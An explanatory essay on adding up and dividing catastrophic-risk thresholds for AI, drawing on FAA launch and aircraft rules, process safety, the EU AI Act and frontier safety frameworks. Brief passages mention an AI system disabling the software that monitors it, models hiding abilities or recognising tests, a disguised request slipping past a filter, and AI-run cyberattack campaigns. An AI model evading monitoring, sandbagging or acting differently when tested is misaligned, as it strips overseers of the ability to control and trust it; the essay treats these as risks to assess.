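Attackers' methods can change within months. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that Anthropic investigated in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms. In November, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. A person stayed heavily involved in the first campaign, so an analyst who had based a yearly estimate on it could have missed attacks like the second.

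In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues discuss several ways to represent such changes. An analyst can give variables different values at different times, add a rule for how defenders respond, or use agent-based modeling, which simulates many attackers and defenders acting and reacting. These methods can represent feedback, but they require assumptions about how people will behave, which adds uncertain numbers.

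The alternative is to keep the model simple and update it often. This seems the better choice for now, because an analyst who can barely estimate today's attack rate is unlikely to predict how gangs will react to next year's defenses. Most workshop participants thought that important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, should trigger updates in addition to any scheduled ones. But they also worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

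### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence directly, with one-way arrows between nodes. Each node is a variable, such as whether a theft or an attack happens, and has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

The stolen-model example is a small network with three nodes and two arrows, one from the theft to each attack. It needs only five numbers: the 1% chance of a theft, and the chance of each attack with and without one. When the analyst learns that one event has happened, the network updates the probabilities of the others. For example, a grid attack would raise the probability of a theft from 1% to

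0.01 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 50%

and the probability of a hospital attack in the same year from 5% to about 47%. A hospital could use this as a reason to disconnect vulnerable computers as soon as the power grid came under attack.

Analysts can also use the network to work back from a disaster to its likely causes, test how strongly each input affects the result, or ask what would happen if a capability or a defense improved. In their white paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues recommend networks for all these purposes and point out that other industries have used them where data are scarce. For instance, Khakzad and colleagues modeled how a small failure in one unit of an industrial plant can spread into a major disaster.

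A network can greatly reduce the number of probabilities the analyst needs to estimate. If the analyst can assume that only a single shared cause links 20 scenarios, they need 41 probabilities instead of more than a million. The analyst still has to estimate how much harm a combination of scenarios does. For example, the network can give the probability that the hospital and grid attacks happen together, but not the number of people they would kill, which the analyst estimates at 2,000.

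Larger networks can quickly become unmanageable. A node with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities. Analysts can reduce the table by assuming that the causes are independent, but that removes some of the interactions the network was meant to represent. Jackson and colleagues also warn that many networks treat each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Analysts have to review the arrows as well as the probabilities, since AI may create new connections. The data may also be biased, for example if security companies exaggerate the threat of phishing to sell their products.

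Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because, they say, simulation usually requires established historical data. This seems overstated, since the SaferAI team ran its simulations on expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues also cite the SaferAI cyber models as examples of Bayesian networks, so an analyst can use a network and still add up scenarios.

Their workshop paper finds that the two approaches have different strengths. A scenario model describes an attack in detail, which helps a company find the step to defend. The proposed network gives less detail about each attack but represents how capabilities, attackers and defenses together determine whether the risk crosses a limit. Many participants doubted that the available data justify very complex models of either kind. The paper recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing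 them. Two models might give different totals but still rank the same safeguard first, which would be enough for a company that only needs to choose a safeguard.

When analysts know that two risks move together but not why, they can use a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas for cases such as correlated failures across many AI agents. Because a copula doesn't represent the cause of the correlation, analysts can't use it to work out what would happen if a safeguard removed that cause. Choosing the right copula is also difficult, and the choice can strongly affect the estimated chance of several disasters happening at once.

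### Analyzing the whole system

According to Touzet and colleagues, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so an analyst can't assess each component separately and conclude that the system is safe. They take this to rule out approaches that simply add up the failure probabilities of individual components.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which represents a system as control loops. Controllers, such as managers or software, give instructions and receive feedback about the results. The analyst looks for situations in which it would be dangerous to give an instruction, to give it too late or not to give it at all, and then looks for what could cause the controller to do so.

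Touzet and colleagues apply this to the release of an AI model. An automated filter checks the model's answers, and a team of people monitors its use. A user disguises a request for a biological protocol, the filter wrongly allows the answer, and the team responds too late to prevent harm. An analyst who tested the filter and the team separately could miss the danger of combining them.

An analyst applying STPA to the security tests at the four companies would treat the testing company as one of the controllers, responsible for keeping the AI model off the internet. The analyst would ask how the AI company would find out if that isolation failed, and who could then stop the test. These questions could reveal the dependence on a single partner before anyone tried to estimate its probability.

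STPA doesn't produce probabilities, however, so it can't show whether a risk exceeds a limit on expected deaths. Chin recommends STPA for risks with feedback and cascading effects, and traditional methods for risks that follow a direct path. STPA can also help analysts who add up scenarios. Leveson's argument applies to adding up component failures, but a scenario can describe an accident in which every component works as designed. STPA is a good way to find such scenarios, and the analyst can then try to estimate their probabilities and include them in the sum.

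### Harms that accumulate

Listing combinations works best when a few events interact strongly, and badly when many small harms gradually weaken a society. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, where a single event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe, from accumulative existential risk. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions such as cyberattacks, manipulation and the loss of trust in institutions build on one another until society can't recover from the next shock. Chin's review of the field includes this distinction and also lists gradual and sudden loss of control separately.

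Suppose there are 20 possible disruptions, each with an independent 30% chance per year. Society can cope with up to 10 in the same year, but 11 or more would cause a collapse. On average there are 6 disruptions a year, and the chance of a collapse is 1.7%. If AI raises the chance of each disruption to 40%, the average rises by a third, to 8, but the chance of a collapse rises to 12.8%, more than seven times as high. A sum that included only the direct harm of each disruption would rise by just a third, because it would leave out the harm from a collapse.

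More than 400,000 combinations of disruptions would cause a collapse in this example, so the analyst can't list them all. But if the disruptions are equally serious, only their number matters, and the analyst can add a single entry for "more than 10 disruptions". The hard part is estimating how many disruptions a society can withstand. If the limit were 8 disruptions instead of 10, the chance of a collapse with AI would be about 40% instead of 12.8%.

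Damage can also build up over several years. Suppose society can repair 5 disruptions a year and collapses when more than 10 remain unrepaired. With 6 new disruptions a year, it would collapse in 11 years. With 8, it would collapse in 4. An analyst who estimates each year separately would miss this, because the number of new disruptions stays the same every year while the unrepaired damage grows. To include the risk, the analyst would have to carry unrepaired damage over into the next year and estimate how fast society can repair it.

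## Setting a limit on the total or on each scenario

If an AI system's risk scenarios add up to 20 expected deaths a year, whether a company should release it depends on how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to set that limit and decide whether it applies to the total, to each scenario or to both.

Koessler and colleagues don't say how much stricter a threshold should be when it covers fewer scenarios, but the additive model gives an answer. Let T be the overall threshold and Tᵢ the threshold for scenario i. A system that meets every scenario threshold is certain to meet the overall threshold only if

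T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ ≤ T

A set of scenario thresholds that satisfies this condition is called an allocation of the overall threshold. Suppose the overall threshold is 10 expected deaths a year and an analyst mistakenly compares each of the five scenarios with 10. All five pass, though the engineered pandemic does so narrowly, and the total is twice the limit. Baybutt, who works in process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks at chemical plants), warns engineers against this mistake in *Issues in Developing and Using Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2013).

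### Rocket launches: from three limits to one

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, used to set a separate limit for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas, and blast waves that travel far from the launch site. The expected number of public casualties from each hazard could be at most 30 in a million per launch. *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for the expected casualties from all three hazards combined.

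The FAA's main reason was consistency with other agencies. It had copied the old figure from the US Air Force, which decided in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches, that it could safely move to 100 in a million for the three hazards together. NASA adopted the same figure that year. By law, the FAA may regulate launches only as far as public safety requires, and it saw no grounds for being stricter with private companies than the government was with its own launches. It also expected to grant fewer exemptions, which would save the industry and the agency between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

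One of those exemptions shows the difference between the two systems. SpaceX wanted to fly the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket back to Cape Canaveral after launch. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch*, clearing the area of visitors, press and other nonessential people would lower the expected casualties to 86 in a million. Nearly all of this risk came from debris, so debris alone was far above its limit of 30, but the total was below 90, the sum of the three old limits. A combined limit of even 90 would have allowed the launch, because one hazard can use the allowance that the others leave unused.

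The new limit also allows more risk than its stated value, because the FAA expresses it to one significant figure. An estimate of up to 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. The highest total that could pass therefore rose by about two thirds, from 90 to 149 in a million. Koessler and colleagues describe the overall threshold as about the same before and after the change, which is true only of the stated numbers.

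ACTA, a company that analyzes launch risks, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 was "real and significant". The FAA replied that the estimates are too rough for a second digit to mean anything. The Delta II rocket, for example, had failed 9 times in 227 launches, and valid methods still gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4% for its next flight. For a new rocket that has succeeded on its first two flights, one standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a 20% chance that the true probability is at least twice as high.

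The FAA is right that nobody can tell a risk of 149 in a million from a risk of 100 in a million. But that is no reason for the rounding to favor the launch company, since the true risk could just as well be higher than the estimate. ACTA proposed a limit of 9 in 100,000, which also has one significant figure but would have let through nothing above 95 in a million. The FAA rejected it, saying it still implied too much precision.

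The same rule also gave launch and reentry separate limits of 1 in 10,000 each, where some missions had previously had a single limit for both. The FAA reasoned that a shared limit would make the reentry calculation depend on the launch's chance of failure. ACTA pointed out that neither limit covers the risk that a spacecraft breaks down in orbit, can't begin its planned reentry, and eventually falls to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed, but said the law allows it to license only deliberate reentries.

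The current rule, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, keeps the combined limit and adds others. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty in a launch. Aircraft and critical assets, such as important satellites, have separate limits. The FAA judges any other hazard case by case, so it can still review a new kind of danger that isn't one of the three in the sum.

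### Aircraft: from one limit to a hundred

Regulators of passenger aircraft went in the opposite direction. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, should have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA explains where this number came from in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers.

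In the 1960s, British regulators needed safety requirements for Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that failures in an airplane's systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that system failures in the new aircraft should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

To check this total, an analyst would have had to estimate every hazard on the airplane and add up the results, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

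10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Manufacturers can check each failure condition against this limit without knowing the probabilities of the others. But the limit is based on an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per airplane. An airplane with 300, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The limit is also approximate, because the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times higher as "on the order of" one in a billion.

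Besides setting a probability limit, the regulators require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA adds that its probability values aren't targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because the whole approach, including the design rules, has worked acceptably in service.

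Equal shares make sense for airplanes because the worst outcome is similar in each case, the loss of one aircraft. In the five-scenario example, the deaths range from 20 to a million. If each scenario's probability were limited to 1 in 1,000 a year, a hospital attack at that limit would contribute 0.02 expected deaths a year and a pandemic 1,000. An equal division for AI would therefore have to limit each scenario's expected harm instead of its probability.

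### Dividing a limit of 10

Suppose a regulator sets an overall limit of 10 expected deaths a year for the system in the five-scenario example, so its developer must halve the total. Preventing one expected death costs $1 million for hospital attacks and pandemics, $2 million for grid attacks, $4 million for loss of control and $5 million for everything else. No safeguard can remove more than 90% of a scenario's contribution. The following table shows the expected deaths that remain under three ways of dividing the limit.

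| Scenario | Contribution now | Limit of 2 for each | Every contribution halved | Cheapest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cyberattack | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Grid attack | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Engineered pandemic | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost | | $22 million | $21 million | $10.1 million |

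**Equal limits** are the easiest to check. A regulator can judge the pandemic estimate before anyone has finished the cyber estimates, and different government departments can each check the risks they know about. But the developer has to pay for more safety than the overall limit requires. The hospital attack and "Everything else" each use only 1 of the 2 expected deaths they are allowed, and the other scenarios can't use what is left over. If the developer could transfer the unused 2 to loss of control, the total would be 10 and the cost would fall from $22 million to $14 million. The old launch rule caused the same problem for the Falcon 9.

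Halving every contribution requires everyone to agree on the starting figures, which gives the developer a reason to exaggerate them. It also penalizes earlier progress, although cutting each scenario by the same proportion looks fair. A developer that had already cut its pandemic risk from 10 to 5 would have to cut it again to 2.5, while a careless competitor still at 10 could stop at 5.

The cheapest plan cuts pandemic and hospital risks by the full 90%, then gets the last 0.1 of the reduction from grid attacks. It costs less than half as much as either alternative and leaves the same total as halving. If every expected death counts equally, these savings are a strong argument for the plan, because the developer could spend the money on preventing more deaths.

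But the plan does nothing about loss of control, which would make up half of the remaining risk. It also barely helps people who live where a grid attack is likely. Baybutt warns that a plant can meet its overall limit while the workers in one area face most of the risk, and recommends dividing the limit among the people at risk as well as checking the total.

The cheapest plan is also the most fragile, because 9 of the 10 deaths it prevents depend on safeguards against one scenario. If those safeguards did not work, the total would be 19, compared with 16 under equal limits and 15 if the developer had halved every contribution. The cost estimates could also be wrong, and this plan is especially sensitive to such errors because it depends on finding the cheapest cuts.

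None of the three plans includes a reason for the developer to stop at 10. Koessler and colleagues describe another common test, which requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those two figures, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further measures aren't worth the cost. Under this test, if society would pay $3 million to prevent a death, the developer in the example should make every available cut to hospital, grid and pandemic risks. That would cost $15.3 million and lower the total to 7.4, below the limit of 10.

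### What counts as one scenario

Suppose the regulator sets a fixed limit of 2 expected deaths a year for each scenario. The engineered pandemic scenario contributes 10, so it fails. The developer replaces it with five scenarios, one for each of five kinds of virus, with 2 expected deaths each. All five pass, although the total risk hasn't changed. The developer may not intend to cheat, since analysts often split scenarios to estimate them more accurately.

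The regulator could recalculate the limits whenever the list changes. With nine entries instead of five, an overall limit of 10 allows about 1.1 for each, so the five viruses exceed their limits. This protects the total but still rewards splitting, because the viruses may contribute 5.6 between them, whereas the pandemic as a single scenario could contribute only 2. To compensate, the limit for each of the four other entries falls from 2 to 1.1.

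The FAA uses a better method for aircraft. It defines a failure condition by its effect on the airplane and its occupants, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that lead to it, and compares the total with the limit. In one worked example, seven combinations cause the same failure, and their probabilities add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, just within the limit of 1 in a billion. If the limit applied to each combination separately, the total could reach 7 in a billion.

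An AI regulator could similarly set one limit for all deaths from biological attacks, whatever the virus and whoever releases it. A developer could still argue about the boundaries, such as where to count the escaped agent's virus from the earlier example. But a few broad types of risk have fewer boundaries than hundreds of narrow scenarios.

Chemical engineers have the same difficulty when they divide a plant's limit. *Allocation of Risk Tolerance Criteria*, a note from Baybutt's consulting firm, Primatech, says that only the limits for a whole facility are truly meaningful and that engineers have to derive every scenario limit from them. The divisor depends on whom the limit protects. If 1,000 scenarios could kill someone at the plant but no more than 100 could kill any particular worker, a limit on each worker's risk should be divided by 100, because dividing by 1,000 would make each scenario's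 limit ten times too strict. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each worker, each scenario may have a 1 in a million chance a year of killing that worker.

Even the count of 100 scenarios is hard to determine, because it has to include large accidents that start elsewhere in the plant and kill the worker along with many others. Baybutt calls such counts "guesstimates" because a scenario has no unique definition. Some scenarios are also far more dangerous than others, so there is no special reason to give each an equal share of the total limit.

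When an F/N line is used to limit each scenario, the overlap between its limits is easy to miss. A scenario that kills 100 people also counts toward the limit on accidents with 10 or more deaths. If the line allows 0.1 of these accidents a year and the 100-death scenario accounts for 0.01, only 0.09 a year is left for a scenario that kills 10 people.

### Leaving a margin

An overall limit covers all harm, including harm the analyst hasn't listed, so the listed scenarios can't use up the whole limit. In Baybutt's example, no worker at a chemical plant should face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. Ordinary accidents such as falls account for 0.9 in 1,000. That leaves 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, for explosions and toxic leaks. An engineer who ignored the ordinary accidents would set the limit for explosions and leaks ten times too high.

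For AI, nobody has records from which to calculate the missing part. If M is the margin for unlisted scenarios, the condition for the listed ones becomes

T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ ≤ T − M

Setting M as a fixed percentage of the overall limit can allow too much risk, because the share of risk missing from the list may grow when the developer adds safeguards. Suppose experts believe that the list misses 20% of the risk before the new safeguards. The four named scenarios contribute 19, so the missing ones contribute 4.75. With an overall limit of 10, setting M at 20% would let the named scenarios contribute 8. But if the new safeguards work only against the named scenarios, the missing ones will still contribute 4.75, and the total will be 12.75. To meet the limit, the developer would have to cut the named scenarios to 5.25.

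This favors safeguards that also work against dangers nobody has thought of. Better security for a model's weights, for example, makes many kinds of misuse harder, whereas a filter for questions about one virus helps only against that virus. The calculation behind the cheapest plan in the table leaves out this advantage because it includes only deaths from listed scenarios.

The developer also needs a margin for errors in the estimates. In process safety, Baybutt considers calculated severities accurate to within a factor of 2 and calculated frequencies to within a factor of 10. The models add another factor of 10, which brings the total uncertainty to at least a factor of 200. A clearly intolerable risk is typically only 1,000 times larger than a broadly acceptable one, so if an estimate falls in the middle of that range, the true risk could be either clearly intolerable or broadly acceptable.

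Dividing every limit by 200 would be safe but useless, since the developer in the example would have to reduce its total to 0.05. Engineers often make cautious assumptions throughout the analysis instead, but then nobody knows how cautious the final number is. Baybutt prefers to calculate a full range for the risk and compare a high percentile of that range with the limit.

The size of the margin depends on whether the developer sets it for the total or for each scenario. In the earlier example of nine scenarios with uncertain estimates, the tops of the nine ranges added up to $1,350 million, but the top of the range for the total was only $1,050 million if the errors were independent. Separate margins therefore make the developer prepare for all nine risks to be at the top of their ranges at once. But setting one margin for the total requires knowing how the errors are related, and if they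 all have the same cause, the smaller margin is too small.

### Using both limits

A regulator can limit both the total risk and the risk from each scenario. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. It requires the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable, "as well as the overall residual risk". "Residual" means the risk that remains after safety measures, not the risk from unlisted scenarios. The paragraph gives no numbers, so someone still has to judge what is acceptable. But showing that each hazard is acceptable on its own isn't enough to meet the requirement.

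When there is an overall limit, the scenario limits no longer have to add up to it. Suppose the regulator keeps the overall limit of 10 and adds a cap of 4 on any one scenario. The five caps add up to 20, so they wouldn't keep the total to 10 by themselves, but they are meant to prevent one danger from dominating. The developer now has to spend $4 million to reduce loss of control from 5 expected deaths to 4, and can make the other cuts at $1 million per expected death. Meeting both limits costs $13 million, compared with $10.1 million for the overall limit alone and $22 million for equal limits of 2. Splitting a scenario into smaller ones could still get around the cap, but it wouldn't change the total.

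Caps also limit the damage from a bad estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to make their estimates artificially low. If only the total were limited, a developer could lower its estimate of pandemic deaths from 10 to 1 without adding any safeguards. The total would fall to 11, and the developer would need to cut only one more expected death. With the caps, it would still have to reduce the risk from loss of control. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. Companies could also ask different people to estimate each stage of a biological attack, so that no assessor can easily skew the final result.

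The launch rule combines two limits, one on the risk to the public as a whole and one on the risk to each person. If 100 people each faced the maximum individual risk of 1 in a million, the expected number of casualties would be 1 in 10,000, which is the collective limit. The individual limit therefore matters most when few people live near the flight path, and the collective limit when many do.

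For an AI system that anyone in the world can use, the individual limit would barely restrict the total number of expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues find that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, and that most seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. A chemical plant endangers perhaps a few thousand neighbors, while an engineered pandemic endangers all 8 billion people. A 1 in a million risk for each of them amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, so a regulator who copied only the individual limit would allow 800 times the total of 10 in the example.

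### Adding up models, companies and years

When a limit applies to each system separately, the total risk from an industry can still rise as the industry grows. The FAA's limit applies to each launch, so 100 launches a year could cause up to 0.01 expected casualties and 1,000 launches up to 0.1. The FAA plans to review its limit periodically, partly because of the number of launches. Similarly, in aviation, a rate of one severe accident per 10 million flight hours means one accident a year if airplanes fly 10 million hours a year, and five if they fly 50 million.

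An AI company could release several models a year, each within a limit of 10. If the models' risks were separate, three models could contribute up to 30 in total. A limit of 10 on each company's total would prevent this, but six companies could still contribute 60 between them. To keep the whole industry at 10, a regulator would have to divide that number among the companies, which would raise the same arguments about equal shares, past risk and cost. An equal division would also have to change whenever a company entered the market.

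Risks are harder to add across companies than across scenarios, though, because the risks of similar models aren't separate. Suppose criminals kill 10 people a year without AI, and six companies then release equally capable models. Access to any one model would raise deaths to 20 a year, and access to all six would also raise them to 20, because a criminal needs only one.

Each model adds 10 deaths compared with a world without AI, so the six contributions add up to 60, although the true increase is 10. If the baseline already includes the other five models, each model adds nothing and the sum is zero. Koessler and colleagues leave open whether a company should count its competitors' models in the baseline, and here neither choice gives contributions that a regulator can add up to get the true increase. The regulator could instead estimate the joint increase directly and assign each company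 an equal share of about 1.7 deaths. Shapley values would give the same result, since the six models are interchangeable.

By this calculation, a company that withdraws its model prevents no deaths if the other five keep theirs on the market, so it has less reason to withdraw alone. Only joint action would reduce the risk, which is an argument for a limit that covers all six.

Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold should be stricter if it covers a shorter period, just as it should be if it covers fewer scenarios. If the risk is steady, a limit of 10 expected deaths a year corresponds to about 0.8 a month. They suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. If a terrorist group starts work with a model's help this year and releases a virus three years later, a count of this year's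 deaths will not include the victims.

A regulator could instead count all the deaths a model will eventually cause toward the limit for the year of its release. The limit would then apply while the developer can still decide not to release the model. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take the weights back. But the analyst would have to predict how people will use the model years from now, what defenses they will have, and whether better models will have replaced it.

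Small yearly risks also build up. In the five-scenario example, the chance of a pandemic or a loss of control is 1 in 50,000 a year. At that rate, the chance over 50 years is about 1 in 1,000. If AI systems became more capable and the yearly risk doubled every year, the total chance would reach 1 in 1,000 in less than six years. A yearly limit prevents that growth only if the company updates its estimates as fast as the systems improve.

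## How AI rules and companies treat the total

Before a developer can check an AI model's test scores against a limit on expected deaths, it has to turn that risk threshold into a capability threshold.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

As mentioned earlier, Koessler and colleagues would start from the accepted risk and work back to the level of ability that exceeds it.

Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add up to 2 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. The developer tests its models on 100 laboratory problems. According to its risk model, an AI model that solves 40 of them would add 0.5 expected deaths a year, and this number would double with every 10 more problems solved. The developer has safeguards, such as a filter on dangerous questions, that would prevent 75% of these deaths.

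| Problems solved | Expected deaths per year without safeguards | Expected deaths per year with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 4 | 1 |
| 80 | 8 | 2 |
| 90 | 16 | 4 |

The risk reaches the limit at 60 problems without safeguards and at 80 with them, which gives the developer two capability thresholds. The developer may release a model that solves more than 60 problems only with the safeguards, and one that solves more than 80 only with stronger ones.

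In general, if the contribution is c₀ at a score of s₀ and doubles every d points, and safeguards prevent a share m of the harm, the contribution reaches the threshold T at a score of

s* = s₀ + d × log₂(T / (c₀(1 − m)))

By the same formula, the threshold without safeguards should be 40 instead of 60 if the risk model's estimates are four times too low, and about 27 if they are ten times too low. If the safeguards are less effective than estimated and prevent only half the deaths, a model that solves 80 problems would add 4 expected deaths a year, twice the limit.

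The developer also needs a margin for progress between tests. If scores rise by 5 points a month and the developer tests every two months, a model that scores 55 today could pass 60 before the next test. The developer would have to prepare its safeguards once a model scores 50.

An overall threshold is harder to convert because the acceptable level of one ability depends on the others. Suppose the regulator limits the total to 10 expected deaths a year, and all other scenarios contribute 3. Biological attacks may then contribute 7, so the threshold without safeguards is 78 problems. If the next model is much better at hacking and the other scenarios contribute 9, biological attacks may contribute only 1, and the threshold falls to 50. The developer can publish a fixed capability threshold for biology only if someone has divided the overall limit among the scenarios.

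### Inform, not determine

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They say companies may also compare a risk estimate directly with a risk threshold before releasing a model. They argue that in both cases the risk threshold should inform the decision but not determine it.

Their main reason is that risk estimates for AI are unreliable, whereas capability test results are much less uncertain. One difficulty in estimating risk is that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defenses.

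Another reason is that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues think this incentive is less direct when companies use the estimates only to set capability thresholds, since the effect on any particular release is harder to see. But in the example above, a company that expects its next model to solve 70 problems can still see that halving its estimates would spare it the cost of safeguards.

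A risk threshold can affect a decision without settling it. If an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to run more thorough tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the release. When companies set capability thresholds, Koessler and colleagues want them to also consider expert judgment and safe design principles, such as having several safeguards in case one fails.

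They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too high, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible when the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it gives companies a lot of freedom. A company that wants to release a model will probably look harder for flaws in a high risk estimate than in a low one. A regulator could reduce this bias by requiring outside review of both high and low estimates.

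Still, Koessler and colleagues see benefits in setting a risk threshold. A company that decides in advance how much risk it will accept has a harder time convincing itself later that a finished model's risk is acceptable. The threshold also gives the company a reason to act on its risk estimates and lets it choose the cheapest safeguards that keep risk below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to deserve a more direct role if estimates become more reliable.

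### What four companies assess

The largest AI companies publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and applies it in periodic risk reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are both in their second versions, though Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with those of 11 other companies.

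All four companies sort risks by area, and none of the approaches below amounts to adding up expected harm across areas.

| Company | Areas covered | How likelihood enters | What the company judges together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons | In words, such as "very unlikely" | The different routes to harm from misaligned AI |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No accepted probability of severe harm | Abilities and safeguards within each category |
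| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and exploratory levels for misaligned AI | No accepted probability of severe harm | Abilities and safeguards within each area |
| Meta | Chemical and biological, cybersecurity, loss of control | Whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | All threat scenarios, with the most serious one setting the level |

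Meta comes closest to the terms of a linear risk model. It lists 12 "threat scenarios", such as small groups with little skill carrying out complex biological work, or criminals using AI to run scams on a much larger scale. It says its thresholds represent "overall risk" and that it aggregates the assessments of the scenarios. But a model reaches the "high" threshold if its release could substantially contribute to any one scenario. The result is a maximum instead of a sum:

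overall level = max(level₁, level₂, …, level₁₂)

Meta doesn't define "substantial contribution" numerically. Suppose it meant adding 2 expected deaths a year in a scenario. A model that added 1.9 in each of the 12 scenarios would add 22.8 in total but still be rated "moderate or lower", which Meta considers safe for broad release without specific safeguards against these scenarios. A model that added 2.1 in one scenario and nothing in the others would need safeguards.

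Taking the maximum requires no common unit for deaths and financial losses. It also avoids double counting, because describing the same attack twice doesn't raise the maximum. Meta also applies its highest threshold, "critical", to some dangers that it can't measure. These include new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it can't bound, if a model would uniquely enable them and Meta can't mitigate them. An analyst adding up risks might leave these out because they have no number to add.

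Even if Meta added up its 12 scenarios, the total would leave out much of the harm from AI. Meta includes only outcomes that nobody could currently cause without general-purpose AI and whose effects are immediate or irreversible. It handles gradual harms through other processes, so the total would omit the slowly accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh describes.

For loss of control, Meta lists failures of oversight, such as an AI system disabling the software that monitors it, rather than the resulting harms, because it considers many of the possible harms not reasonably foreseeable. This makes the scenarios easier to test for, but an analyst who wanted to add them to the biological scenarios would have no death count to use.

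### Verdicts in words

Anthropic's approach is closer to a written argument than to a calculation. The first threat model in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims. For example, it thinks its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. If they did, it thinks catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

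Anthropic then assesses each route to harm and the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. The overall assessment covers several routes at once, so it is a judgment about a total, but only for one threat model. Chemical and biological weapons have a separate threshold, which Anthropic had recently updated.

Words like these accurately reflect how little anyone knows, but readers can't combine them reliably. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and assume a 30% chance that mitigation fails, which gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophic harm. Another reader of the same two claims might choose 5% and 45%, which gives about 2.3%, more than seven times as high. If each area of risk has its own chain of such claims, the total could differ even more from reader to reader.

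The claims can also fail together. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and might recognize tests more often than it believes. Either mistake could weaken several of the eight claims at once. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, but that review is hardly independent if the concern is that Claude might be misaligned. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covers reviews by outside experts, which offer better protection.

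OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of it is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues report that the definition is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's abilities in each category and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

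OpenAI's capability thresholds also have no common unit. One threshold for AI self-improvement is met if a model helps researchers achieve a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Faster research may well increase every other risk, but an analyst would need a separate risk model to convert research speed into expected deaths.

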